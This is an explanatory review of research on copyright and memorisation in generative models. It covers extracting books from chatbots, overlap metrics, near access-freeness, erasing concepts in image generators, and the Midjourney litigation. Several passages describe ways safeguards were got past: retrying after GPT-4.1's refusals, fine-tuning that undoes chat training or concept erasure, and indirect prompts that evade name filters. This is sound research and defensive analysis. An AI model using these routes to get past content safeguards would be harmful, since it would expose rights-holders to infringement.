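| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

*Harry Potter* was an extreme case here too. The researchers tried to extract eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts recovered 10% of the text or less. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two public domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. None of the models began to reproduce the older novel *The Duchess War* or a novel from July 2025 that was too recent for any of them to have seen. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced is about 3,700 words.

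These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly report a single run. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is especially easy to misread, because the model refused to continue after the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, so the refusals had hidden some of what GPT-4.1 had memorised. For any chatbot, a low score might mean that it memorised little, that its safeguards work well, or that the testers made too little effort to extract the text.

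### Fine-tuning on one author, copying from others

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claims about recovering memorised text through fine-tuning. They cut novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. A company building a writing assistant might fine-tune a model in much the same way without intending to copy anyone.

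The researchers tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the summaries in its own words and never matched more than 26 words in a row of the original text. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's books alone, it reproduced a 467-word passage from Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games*. By the researchers' measure, the fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

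Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *The Hunger Games*, and a summary can't supply 467 words in the right order. So the model must have stored the passage in pretraining, and chat training didn't remove it.

The choice of Murakami made little difference. Five randomly chosen pairs of authors gave similar results, and so did fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and testing on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had a much smaller effect. Liu and colleagues think real books work better because they resemble the text used in pretraining, so training on them brings back memorised text. If they are right, a customer who fine-tunes only on works that are free to use could still get a model that reproduces living authors' work.

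The models also tended to reproduce parts of a book they had not been asked about. Of the passages longer than 20 words that GPT-4o copied, 39.9% came from outside the summarised excerpt. This is good evidence that the wording of those passages came from the weights rather than the prompt.

Fine-tuning had weakened the protection inside the model, but it couldn't affect Google's output filter, which ran outside the model and still caught some of this copying. The filter returned empty answers for several books, including *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, and Liu and colleagues say this lowered some of Gemini's scores.

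### How five-word matches add up

The evidence for the 85–90% figure is much weaker than the evidence for the long passages. Cooper published a critique of the figure in 2026, partly because people in copyright lawsuits had asked him about citing the paper. He worked on both book studies above and on the ChatGPT attack, so he is defending standards he helped to set, but readers can check most of his objections against the paper's tables.

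Liu and colleagues generated 100 answers for every excerpt. Their software looked for runs of five or more consecutive words that appeared both in an answer and anywhere in the book. It ignored five-word runs that were also in the summary and marked the remaining matches in the book. The score is the share of the book's words marked after the software pooled all the answers.

Suppose a book contains this sentence of 25 words: "Nora locked the shop at six and walked down to the harbour, where her brother was mending a net in the last of the light." The summary in the prompt is "Nora closes her shop at six and finds her brother at the harbour, repairing a net." The model has never seen the book, and three of its answers include these sentences:

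| Sentence in the answer | Words that match the book | Number of words marked |
|---|---|---|
| Nora put on her coat and walked down to the harbour to look for him. | and walked down to the harbour | 6 |
| The boats turned gold in the last of the light. | in the last of the light | 6 |
| Nora could see that her brother was mending a sail. | her brother was mending a | 5 |

Together the answers mark 17 of the sentence's 25 words, which gives a memorisation score of 68% on this measure. No answer shares more than six words in a row with the sentence, so with a ten-word minimum the score would be zero.

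Two of these matches are ordinary English phrases, and pooling 100 answers makes chance matches likely. The software also marks every place in the book where the phrase occurs, even if the model wrote it only once. Cooper points out that researchers normally require a match of about 37 words for this reason.

The third match shows how the summary can lead the model to the original wording. The summary mentioned that Nora had a brother who was repairing a net, so the model needed little invention to write "her brother was mending a". The software still counted the match because the summary never used those five words in that order. The real summaries revealed much more. They were about half as long as the excerpts, kept the events in order and included on average 57% of the names. Cooper also found an instruction in the released code, which the paper doesn't mention, for GPT-4o to use every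 sentence of the summary in order.

Running the same procedure on books published after the models' training would show how much of the score comes from chance and leakage, because any match would be false. Both book studies included such a check, but *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did not. Its closest equivalent was the experiment with machine-written stories. After fine-tuning on those, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning, while its longest verbatim passage stayed at 18 words. Cooper objects that the researchers described this result as "near-zero extraction", arguing that they can't treat 19.4% as almost nothing in a control and then take the same score in the main experiment to mean that a model has memorised a fifth of a book.

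That control doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4o scored 72.3% on the same novel after fine-tuning on Murakami. Cooper replies that fine-tuning on real fiction may have taught the model to turn a summary into more novel-like prose, which would produce more accidental matches. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the Murakami version also copied 551 passages of more than 20 words. But without a test on unseen books, nobody can say how much of the gap it explains.

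The results for individual books show how little the score can mean. These are for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami:

| Book | Score | Longest passage in one answer | Passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Acts* | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |
| *The Client* | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *Coraline* | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |

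Nearly half of John Grisham's *The Client* counts as memorised, although no answer reproduced more than 20 words of it in a row. Cooper found 24 cases like this among the 243 combinations of book and model, with scores between 20% and 51%.

### What it would cost to copy a book this way

Liu and colleagues suggest that readers might use a model to get around a paywall, but they don't report what their experiments cost. Cooper estimated the cost for GPT-4o alone. Generating a hundred answers for every excerpt of 81 books would take about 810 million output tokens, which would cost roughly $10,100 at OpenAI's discounted price of $12.50 per million. The prompts would add about 625 million tokens at $2.225 per million, or $1,400. The total is about $11,500, or $142 a book.

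That is not much more than the $120 it cost to get *Harry Potter* out of Claude. But Claude produced nearly the whole novel in order, while the fine-tuned models produce about a hundred times as much text as the book contains, and only someone who already has the book can pick out the matching pieces scattered through it. The summaries in the prompts also have to come from the book. Cooper is right that this is no substitute for buying a copy. The extraction matters more to an author who objects to a few pages turning up in someone else's work, because a single answer can contain a 400-word passage.

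### The figures added to the paper

Liu and colleagues don't reply to Cooper by name, but the current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes some of the information he said was missing. It now breaks the scores down by match length. When the researchers fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, 76.6% of the marked words were in matches of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more.

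The average score in those tests was 48.5%, so matches of 50 words or more covered only about 3% of a typical book (5.6% of 48.5%). The original scores greatly exaggerated how much of an ordinary book the models could reproduce. For a few bestsellers, though, even the stricter count is alarming. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* in matches of at least 50 words. Cooper's complaint about short matches doesn't apply to these figures.

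The paper also estimates how high a model can score by chance. When the researchers compared 30 of the books with answers the models had written about unrelated books, the average score was 11.1%, well below the main results. But the summaries behind those answers described the unrelated books, so they couldn't leak names and events from the 30 books being compared. The estimate therefore accounts for coincidence but not for leakage.

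Finally, Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that revealed more about an excerpt led to longer copied passages. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found almost no relationship. This supports the view that the long passages came from memory, which Cooper already accepts. It reveals little about the short matches, because the researchers looked only at the longest match for each excerpt. Testing the models on books they can't have seen would still be the best way to settle the matter.

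### How much chat training might erase

The long passages show that chat training leaves a good deal of memorised text in the weights. It is harder to tell whether chat training removes any. The most relevant evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released both the base model and the chat version. Liu and colleagues scored both with the same five-word measure.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Score |
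|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| After chat training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

For some books, the chat version scored no better than 11.1%, the chance level the researchers had measured in other models. An outsider testing only that version could easily have concluded that the text was gone. Fine-tuning only on English data then restored most of the score, even for two French novels. The exact percentages share the weaknesses of the other five-word scores, but a rise this large would be hard to explain if chat training had erased the books.

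The scores didn't fully return to the base model's highest level. Chat training may have destroyed some of the stored text, or this particular fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out. An extraction test can't show which happened, because failing to extract a passage doesn't prove that it is gone. For example, GPT-4.1 seemed able to reproduce only one chapter of *Harry Potter* until the researchers asked for the others.

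It is safest for developers to assume that anyone who can fine-tune a chat model may be able to recover text it memorised in pretraining. That includes everyone who downloads an open-weight model, and customers of companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. A developer that wants to claim it has removed a book should fine-tune the model on other text, then check again whether it reproduces long passages from the book, using a book the model has never seen as a comparison.

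## Can an automatic test tell infringement from lawful similarity?

Searching a model's answers for long passages from a book measures repeated words. Copyright infringement depends on whether someone took protected expression, which can include non-literal copying. This difference matters at every stage of development, because engineers need a rule for which documents to remove from the training data, a score to fine-tune against, and a rule for which answers to block. If they can measure only word overlap, they will reduce word overlap, and the model may still copy in ways a court would recognise.

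Measuring overlap is sometimes enough to tell infringement from lawful similarity. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* generated with Llama 3.1 70B was 99.2% similar to the original on simple measures. Most of the differences were formatting and American spellings. Cases are more difficult when the copied passage is shorter or the resemblance is looser.

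### Which matches matter

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers and lawyers have both confused memorisation with copying. The paper relies on a distinction in US law between thin and thick protection. A news article that mostly reports facts has thin protection, so only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes. A novel with well-developed characters has thick protection, so a rewritten version can infringe without repeating a sentence.

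| What a test finds | What it suggests about copyright, on this view |
|---|---|
| Long word-for-word passages | A real risk, even for thinly protected works |
| A reworded story with a novel's characters and plot | A real risk, even if the model memorised no passage |
| Titles, characters' names and short quotations | The model has seen the book, but has not necessarily infringed |
| Phone numbers and other facts | Memorisation of something copyright doesn't protect |
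| Idioms and stock product pictures | Probably too generic to protect |

Haviv and colleagues also object that testers often supply part of the answer. Researchers who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby*, for instance, prompted the model with other passages from it, whereas a PDF reader can display a file without the user supplying any of its text. Haviv and colleagues therefore doubt that extraction proves the model contains a copy in the legal sense. They want researchers to evaluate outputs instead, asking whether an output resembles protected expression, whether the resemblance is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether it would have arisen without access to the work.

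The objection is weaker for *Harry Potter*, because the prompt contained only the book's first few words. Cooper and Grimmelmann also reject the conclusion, since they hold that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised. If they are right, a test of outputs misses the copies inside the model.

Haviv and colleagues suggest using generative models to judge how generic an expression is, since generic material appears in many works. This would need care because famous novels also appear all over the web, so a simple count could make the best-known writing look the least protected. Haviv and colleagues stress that popularity alone doesn't end protection.

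### Near access-freeness

The best-known mathematical proposal starts from the question of what a model would have produced without access to the work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model p with a "safe" model that never saw it. They call p near access-free if, for every prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y | x)

The number k, in bits, limits how far p can depart from the safe model. The same limit applies to the combined probability of all outputs that resemble the work.

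Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of one in four. Its probability of producing the whole passage is 0.25^50, or 2^-100, which is about one in 10^30. If k is 20, the real model's probability is at most 2^-80, or about one in 10^24. If k is 95, the limit rises to 2^-5, or about 3%, and if k is 100, there is no limit. The acceptable k also depends on the work, because at the same one in four per token, the safe model would produce a ten-token line of verse with probability 2^-20, and even a k of 20 would give no protection.

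To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, they keep the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scale these up so that they add to 1. Suppose one model outputs poem A half the time, the other outputs poem B half the time, and neither can produce the other's poem. The smaller probability for each poem is zero, so the combined model produces neither. If the two models assign the same probability to every other output, scaling doubles those probabilities, which makes k one bit.

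This definition keeps copying from being much more likely than coincidence, but it doesn't determine whether two works are too similar. It applies only to outputs, so a model whose weights encoded the entire training set could satisfy it. Vyas and colleagues leave aside whether training is fair use.

### Objections to the guarantee

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect a model. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that such measures are both too strict and too lenient for copyright. They are too strict because the law lets anyone use ideas, facts and public-domain works, and sometimes even protected expression. But other documents may quote a work, so even the "safe" model's training data may contain its text, which makes the measures too lenient.

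Lee and colleagues object that the idea misreads the law, because a person who copies one source can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same words from another. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees that the proposed legal defence fails, because a defendant who used the model had access to the work through it. Cohen also proves that the definition doesn't always make similar outputs rare, so it can't be relied on for that purpose either.

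The limit applies to each answer separately. Every answer may reveal up to k bits of the training data, so someone who asks enough questions could reconstruct all of it, even from a model that satisfies the definition.

The two-model method can also fail on a single prompt. Cohen imagines a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a user enters the description, the model trained on that work outputs the work with probability 1. The other model might give it a probability of 10^-30. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is 10^-30 for the work and zero for everything else, so after scaling, the combined model outputs the work every time. The inequality still holds, but k rises to about 100 bits.

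Nobody would deliberately build a product this way, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still help in practice. But he also discusses an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with a similar protection. In one test, repeated attempts raised the chance of an infringing picture from 0.40% to 13.64%. The researchers had altered the published algorithm, so the result is strong but not conclusive evidence of a weakness.

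### Protection for careful users

Cohen proposes a guarantee for users who don't themselves cause the copying. He takes the idea from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. A user's clean-room risk is the chance that they would still copy a work if the model had been trained without it or anything derived from it. Training is "(κ, β)-clean" if every user whose clean-room risk is at most β has a risk of at most κ with the real model. The test covers everything the user does before producing a final work, including repeated prompts.

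Cohen proves that differentially private training can provide this guarantee if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no more than one item in it derives from any copyrighted work. A golden dataset could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. The user's risk is then at most

κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

N is the number of copyrighted works in the data, while ε and δ set how strong the privacy protection is. If ε is 5, δ is zero and N is 200,000, the real risk can be about 30 million times the clean-room risk, β. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% real risk therefore needs a β of about 3 × 10^-9. A bestselling novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs about 3 × 10^-17. Cohen's figures for these examples, 10^-6 and 10^-15, are less strict and appear to leave out the factor e^ε.

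He guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10^-6 or perhaps 10^-9. By the formula, the toast is then a borderline case, and the novelist should write without the model. The formula overstates the risk, though, because it sums over every work in the data, including those nothing like what the user is writing.

Cohen calls a golden dataset large enough for pretraining "hopeless", but thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible, which could be enough for fine-tuning. Protecting the fine-tuning data would not protect books the base model had already memorised. Nobody, including the user, can measure β. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule under which the model's provider pays damages if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could check how often it appears, although deciding which items derive from the same work would still take legal judgement.

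### Combining two models

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) turns near access-freeness into a practical method, CP-Fuse, which combines two models trained on separate copyrighted works. CP-Fuse tracks how likely each model was to produce the text so far, and favours the other model when one begins to dominate. This makes it hard to continue a passage that only one model has memorised.

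To test it, they fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights on sets of 3,000 examples, going through each set 50 times, until the models reproduced the examples. The table gives results for one of the two sets in each task. Match lengths are averages for the worst 5% of cases, and a plagiarism detector scored the code from 0 to 1.

| Method | Exact match, maths abstracts (characters) | Exact match, code (characters) | Code plagiarism score |
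|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,398 | 1,470 | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to copy | 1,023 | 1,361 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 111 | 165 | 0.99 |
| Vyas and colleagues' method, token by token | 342 | 273 | 1.00 |
| CP-Fuse | 56 | 70 | 0.03 |

MemFree, which blocks exact sequences, shortened the matches in the code by almost 90%, but the plagiarism detector still scored the code as almost completely copied. Developers who measured only exact matches would have thought the problem was mostly solved. MemFree also solved fewer problems in a separate programming test (32%, compared with 47% for CP-Fuse), partly because changing one variable name can break a program.

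CP-Fuse depends on keeping each protected work out of the training data of at least one of its two models. That is easy with 3,000 chosen examples but much harder with web data, where quotations from a famous novel would end up in both training sets. Abad and colleagues had not tested the method on larger models or real copyrighted books. Although CP-Fuse combines the models only when someone uses them, developers must decide how to split the data before training.

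*Anchored Decoding* uses a model trained on openly licensed text as the safe model, so it doesn't need to split the data. It compares its method with others on Llama 3.1 70B, at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama and the safe model. With its method, 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 44% for the next best method, 37% for MemFree and 20% for CP-Fuse. The comparison is a little unfair to CP-Fuse, which is designed for two equally capable models.

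The measured fall in copying is better evidence for the method than the formal guarantee. The researchers tried allowances of 0.1 to 20 per token over 200-token answers, or 20 to 4,000 in total, but a total of 100 bits would already remove all the protection in the 50-token example above. The guarantee also limits the average divergence over possible answers, which is weaker than a limit on every answer. Most of the evidence that copying fell, however, concerns exact or nearly exact text.

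### Measuring copied plots and characters

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure non-literal copying in text. They used study-guide summaries of 118 copyrighted novels to list each book's main events and characters. They gave a model the beginning of a story based on one event and asked for an original story. Software then counted how many of the novel's other events and characters appeared in the result. A story counted as copying if it included more than five events or more than three characters whose names were not in the prompt. A separate test, on 16 books, measured nearly exact copying.

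| Model | Nearly exact copying | Copied events | Copied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| With an instruction not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| With MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| After chat training | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| After chat training | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

MemFree nearly eliminated literal copying but didn't reduce the other two kinds. Chat training reduced all three in Llama, but in Mixtral it increased the copying of events. These models are now old, but developers still can't assume that a protection against one kind of copying works against another.

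The test makes mistakes. Human annotators agreed with only 68% of the events the software found. They agreed with 93% of the characters, but only because the software was looking for names, which copyright doesn't protect on their own. If a model copied a character in detail but changed the name, the test could miss the copying. Counting events also doesn't distinguish an original plot from a stock one, or a parody from an imitation.

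Another approach looks for signs inside the model that it is about to copy. *ISACL* (2025) found that this worked less well for paraphrased copying than for literal copying in Llama 3.1 70B.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* describes PSALM, a more ambitious test meant to follow EU copyright law. A language model acts as judge, giving six scores for similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world. It gives four more for parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements, which may make a similarity lawful. Specific details count for more than general features, so copying a fictional city's layout raises the score more than having an internally consistent world.

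The researchers tried PSALM on a model with 1 billion weights, fine-tuned on about 500 passages from translated Dutch literature written before 1900. Fine-tuning increased similarity on every measure of copying. Unlearning then reduced it substantially but left detectable traces of the authors' styles. The model was already noticeably similar in style to the works before fine-tuning, so a developer would need to subtract that baseline before treating a score as evidence of copying.

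Researchers also disagree about which similarities count legally. PSALM treats writing style as relevant to infringement, while Vyas and colleagues assume that US law doesn't protect style. A high style score could therefore be a warning of infringement under PSALM's view but irrelevant under theirs.

The researchers checked each of PSALM's ten scores on only five pairs of texts written for the purpose. A score could qualify for use even if it was wrong on one of the five pairs, provided the average error was small. The researchers say legal experts must still establish how the scores relate to infringement. For now, a developer could use the scores to choose which outputs a lawyer should read, but a low score would not show that an output was lawful.

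## How protections at each stage have worked in image generators

Non-literal copying is easier to study in image generators than in text models, because almost anyone can recognise Super Mario in a picture, while a reader may need several pages to notice that a story has borrowed a novel's plot. Developers have also publicly tried data filtering, later training and output filters on image generators since 2022.

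### Filtering the pictures

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company first removed violent and sexual images. Engineers started with a few hundred labelled examples of each kind, then improved their classifiers by having people label the images that were hardest to classify. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, reasoning that they could add images later but would struggle to make a model forget what it had learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless.

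To measure the effect, OpenAI trained an earlier model, GLIDE, with and without the filtering. The filtered version produced less graphic content but was more biased. The unfiltered model produced mostly images of men for the prompt "a ceo", and the filtered one produced almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

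The company corrected this by reweighting, which makes some images count for more in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures are cats, but counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability p that a picture came from the unfiltered dataset and not the filtered one. The picture's weight is then

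p / (1 − p)

so a picture with p = 0.8 counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. Reweighting needs some suitable pictures to work with, so it can't restore a subject that the filter has removed completely. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* again names the filtering classifier as a possible source of bias in the next model.

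Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 after removing sexual images from the training data. Users complained that the model drew people badly. The filter had also discarded many ordinary pictures of people, and the company relaxed it for version 2.1 two weeks later.

Deduplication worked better. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 captions from its training data and found a few hundred copies of training images. Most were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data, such as the same clock showing different times. Comparing every pair would have been slow, so the engineers grouped similar images and compared only those in the same group. With one grouping, they found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a sample, and by combining five different groupings, they found 97%.

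Removing the duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter, yet human judges slightly preferred pictures from the model trained on the smaller dataset. When OpenAI repeated the test with the same 50,000 captions, it found no copies, even after comparing each new picture with the entire training set.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

A developer has to remove child sexual abuse images from the training data whatever other protections it uses, because possessing them is a crime and every further copy harms the victim again. An output filter leaves the images in the training data, so it prevents neither the crime nor the harm.

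LAION-5B, which Schuhmann (2022) introduced as the largest public dataset of its kind, contains links to over 5.8 billion images, with their captions. Developers who downloaded the images could therefore acquire illegal ones without knowing it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries that it suspected linked to child abuse images, and child-protection organisations confirmed many of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, after checking the entries against lists of known material from such organisations.

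The suspected entries were fewer than one in a million, so even an accurate classifier would probably have flagged far more lawful pictures than illegal ones. Matching against lists of known images is far more precise, but it can't find images that nobody has reported. Cleaning the dataset had no effect on models already trained on it.

Developers need to remove illegal images from the training data, but an image generator can still produce such images by combining subjects it learned from separate lawful pictures. Developers therefore also have to keep pornography in general out of the training data, check the outputs, or do both.

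### Erasing a concept after training

Concept erasure is the image equivalent of unlearning in text models. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in a picture, and the prompt changes that prediction. Erasure fine-tunes the model so that a chosen phrase no longer steers it towards the unwanted subject. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, train the model to match this target when the prompt is "gun":

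target = ε(no prompt) − λ[ε("gun") − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the original model's prediction and λ sets the strength of the erasure. The part in brackets is the influence of the word "gun", and the minus sign reverses it. If the original model predicts 0.5 for one value without a prompt and 0.7 with "gun", then with λ = 1 the target is 0.3, so the word now pushes the picture away from guns.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates a direct change to the weights that connect words to the picture, without a training run. The edit changes the model's response to a phrase but does not remove every trace of the subject. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which no prompt should produce the unwanted output.

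Erased concepts can also return by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. They ran similar tests with the character Iron Man and with unsafe images, such as violence and self-harm. The table gives the share of test images in which software detected the erased content, before and after fine-tuning, for four of the seven methods they tried.

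| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | 14% → 95% | 0% → 10% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 37% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 10% → 27% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 65% → 67% |

UCE held up best, but it gave little protection against unsafe images to begin with, since about two-thirds of the pictures were still unsafe immediately after the erasure. Some models also produced erased objects that nobody had requested, including one that drew a car when asked for an aeroplane.

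UCE's stability has limits too. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) successfully used light fine-tuning to restore objects that UCE and ESD had erased. Many of the recovered pictures closely resembled the original model's. As with memorised books, the later training had apparently hidden much of what the models had learned without removing it.

Li and colleagues tried to make erasure withstand later fine-tuning. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned it on four pictures of a dog, as a hobbyist might to generate pictures of a pet. With ESD, the share of test prompts that produced a gun rose from 2% to 24%. During erasure, their own method leaves unchanged the 30 attention heads that ordinary fine-tuning altered least. Attention heads are small parts of the network that combine information from the prompt and the picture. With this method the share rose from 0% to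 6%, compared with 0% to 34% when they let erasure change any head.

Their explanation for this success is less convincing, because protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, also kept the final rate at 4%. The choice of heads mattered only against prompts designed to defeat the erasure, which succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads protected and about 40% with the others. The researchers also acknowledge that their method offers no guarantee if someone fine-tunes the model on pictures of guns.

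### Removing characters without a list

A developer can't erase every character one at a time, and image quality tends to fall as more are erased. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Unconsciously Forget*, 2025) therefore tried to reduce memorisation in the image model FLUX without specifying what it should forget. They switched off as much of the network as they could while keeping its images for 256 ordinary prompts close to the originals. They expected the parts they switched off to include those responsible for particular characters and faces.

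For prompts about comic-book characters, GPT-4o detected copyrighted content in 42.6% of the original model's pictures and 10.2% of the pruned model's. For celebrities, the rate fell from 43.2% to 17.4%. Stronger pruning reduced the celebrity rate to 5.3% but made the pictures noticeably worse until the researchers trained the model further.

The measured amount of copyrighted content depended heavily on which AI model judged the pictures. LLaVA, the second judge, detected it in 90.5% of the original comic-book pictures, over twice GPT-4o's figure, although it also recorded a large fall after pruning. These detections are of recognisable subjects, a much looser test than near-exact copying. The pruning cannot distinguish a copyrighted character from any other specific subject that the 256 prompts do not cover, so it may also remove lawful knowledge.

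### Checking prompts and pictures

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a separate safety checker, which compares each finished picture with a short list of mainly sexual concepts and withholds the picture if the match is too close. Anyone running the model on their own computer could leave the checker out, and it wasn't designed to detect violence or copyrighted characters.

Characters are difficult to block because users can generate them without naming them. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. The words most likely to produce a character were those that often appeared beside its name in LAION's captions. A user can therefore generate a famous character unintentionally, and a filter that checks only for names won't prevent this.

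The researchers tested two protections on 50 characters. One was prompt rewriting, in which a language model rewrites the request as a more generic description before the image model receives it. OpenAI uses this with DALL·E. The other was a negative prompt, a list of words that the software steers the picture away from at each step. The table shows how many of the 50 characters, on average, GPT-4V recognised in pictures from Playground v2.5, an open-weight model.

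| Negative prompt | Original request | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| Character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

On its own, rewriting requests failed to block nearly half of the characters that had appeared without it. In one example, the rewritten request for Mario omitted his name but kept his moustache, blue overalls and red cap. Combining the two protections worked much better, cutting detections from 33 to about 2 on Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 28 to 11 on a video model. The pictures still had the general features a user might want, such as being a cartoon mouse.

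These results depend on the service already knowing which character to avoid. A real service would have to infer the character from the request and would sometimes be wrong. The study by He and colleagues used GPT-4V only to measure the results, but a company could use a similar model to check pictures before delivering them. GPT-4V was right 82.5% of the time, so a filter that relied on it alone would make many mistakes.

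### Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

Disney and Universal allege in their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) that Midjourney, a subscription image generator, could have left their films out of its training data, rejected prompts that asked for their characters, or screened the resulting pictures. They point out that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity, and that competitors have copyright filters. *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, a note on the case by the law firm Sterne Kessler, observes that Midjourney's moderation backfired by giving the studios this argument.

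The studios' main claim, that Midjourney itself copies their works in training and in its outputs, doesn't depend on the missing safeguards. The safeguards matter more to the studios' alternative claim, which is that even if subscribers make the copies, Midjourney contributes to the infringement by not taking simple steps to prevent it. The studios also want an order forbidding Midjourney to offer its service "without appropriate copyright protection measures". Midjourney might be able to satisfy that part of an order by adding filters, without retraining its models. By contrast, the main copyright question left for the British court in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* was whether the model itself was an infringing copy.

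Midjourney denies most of the allegations and argues that its copying is fair use. It also says the studios have used its service and trained their own models on copyrighted material. In Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the entertainment lawyer Kelsey Farish says leaving legal compliance to customers is a "weak argument", but adds that not every instance of copying is unlawful. A filter that blocked every picture of Darth Vader would also block lawful parodies.

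The court has not yet ruled on whether Midjourney needed filters. In July 2026, the company asked the court to reject the contributory infringement claim, citing a March Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The request was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

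The studios and Midjourney have both had to disclose evidence. In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. PayAuthors reports that in September the court approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a copy of all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The experts can check directly which of the studios' works Midjourney used.

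### Lessons for text models

Deduplication helps with both image and text models, but OpenAI's success with images is hard to match in text, where other documents also quote passages from a novel. In either medium, deduplication can't keep a model from learning a famous character, because the character appears in many works that are not duplicates.

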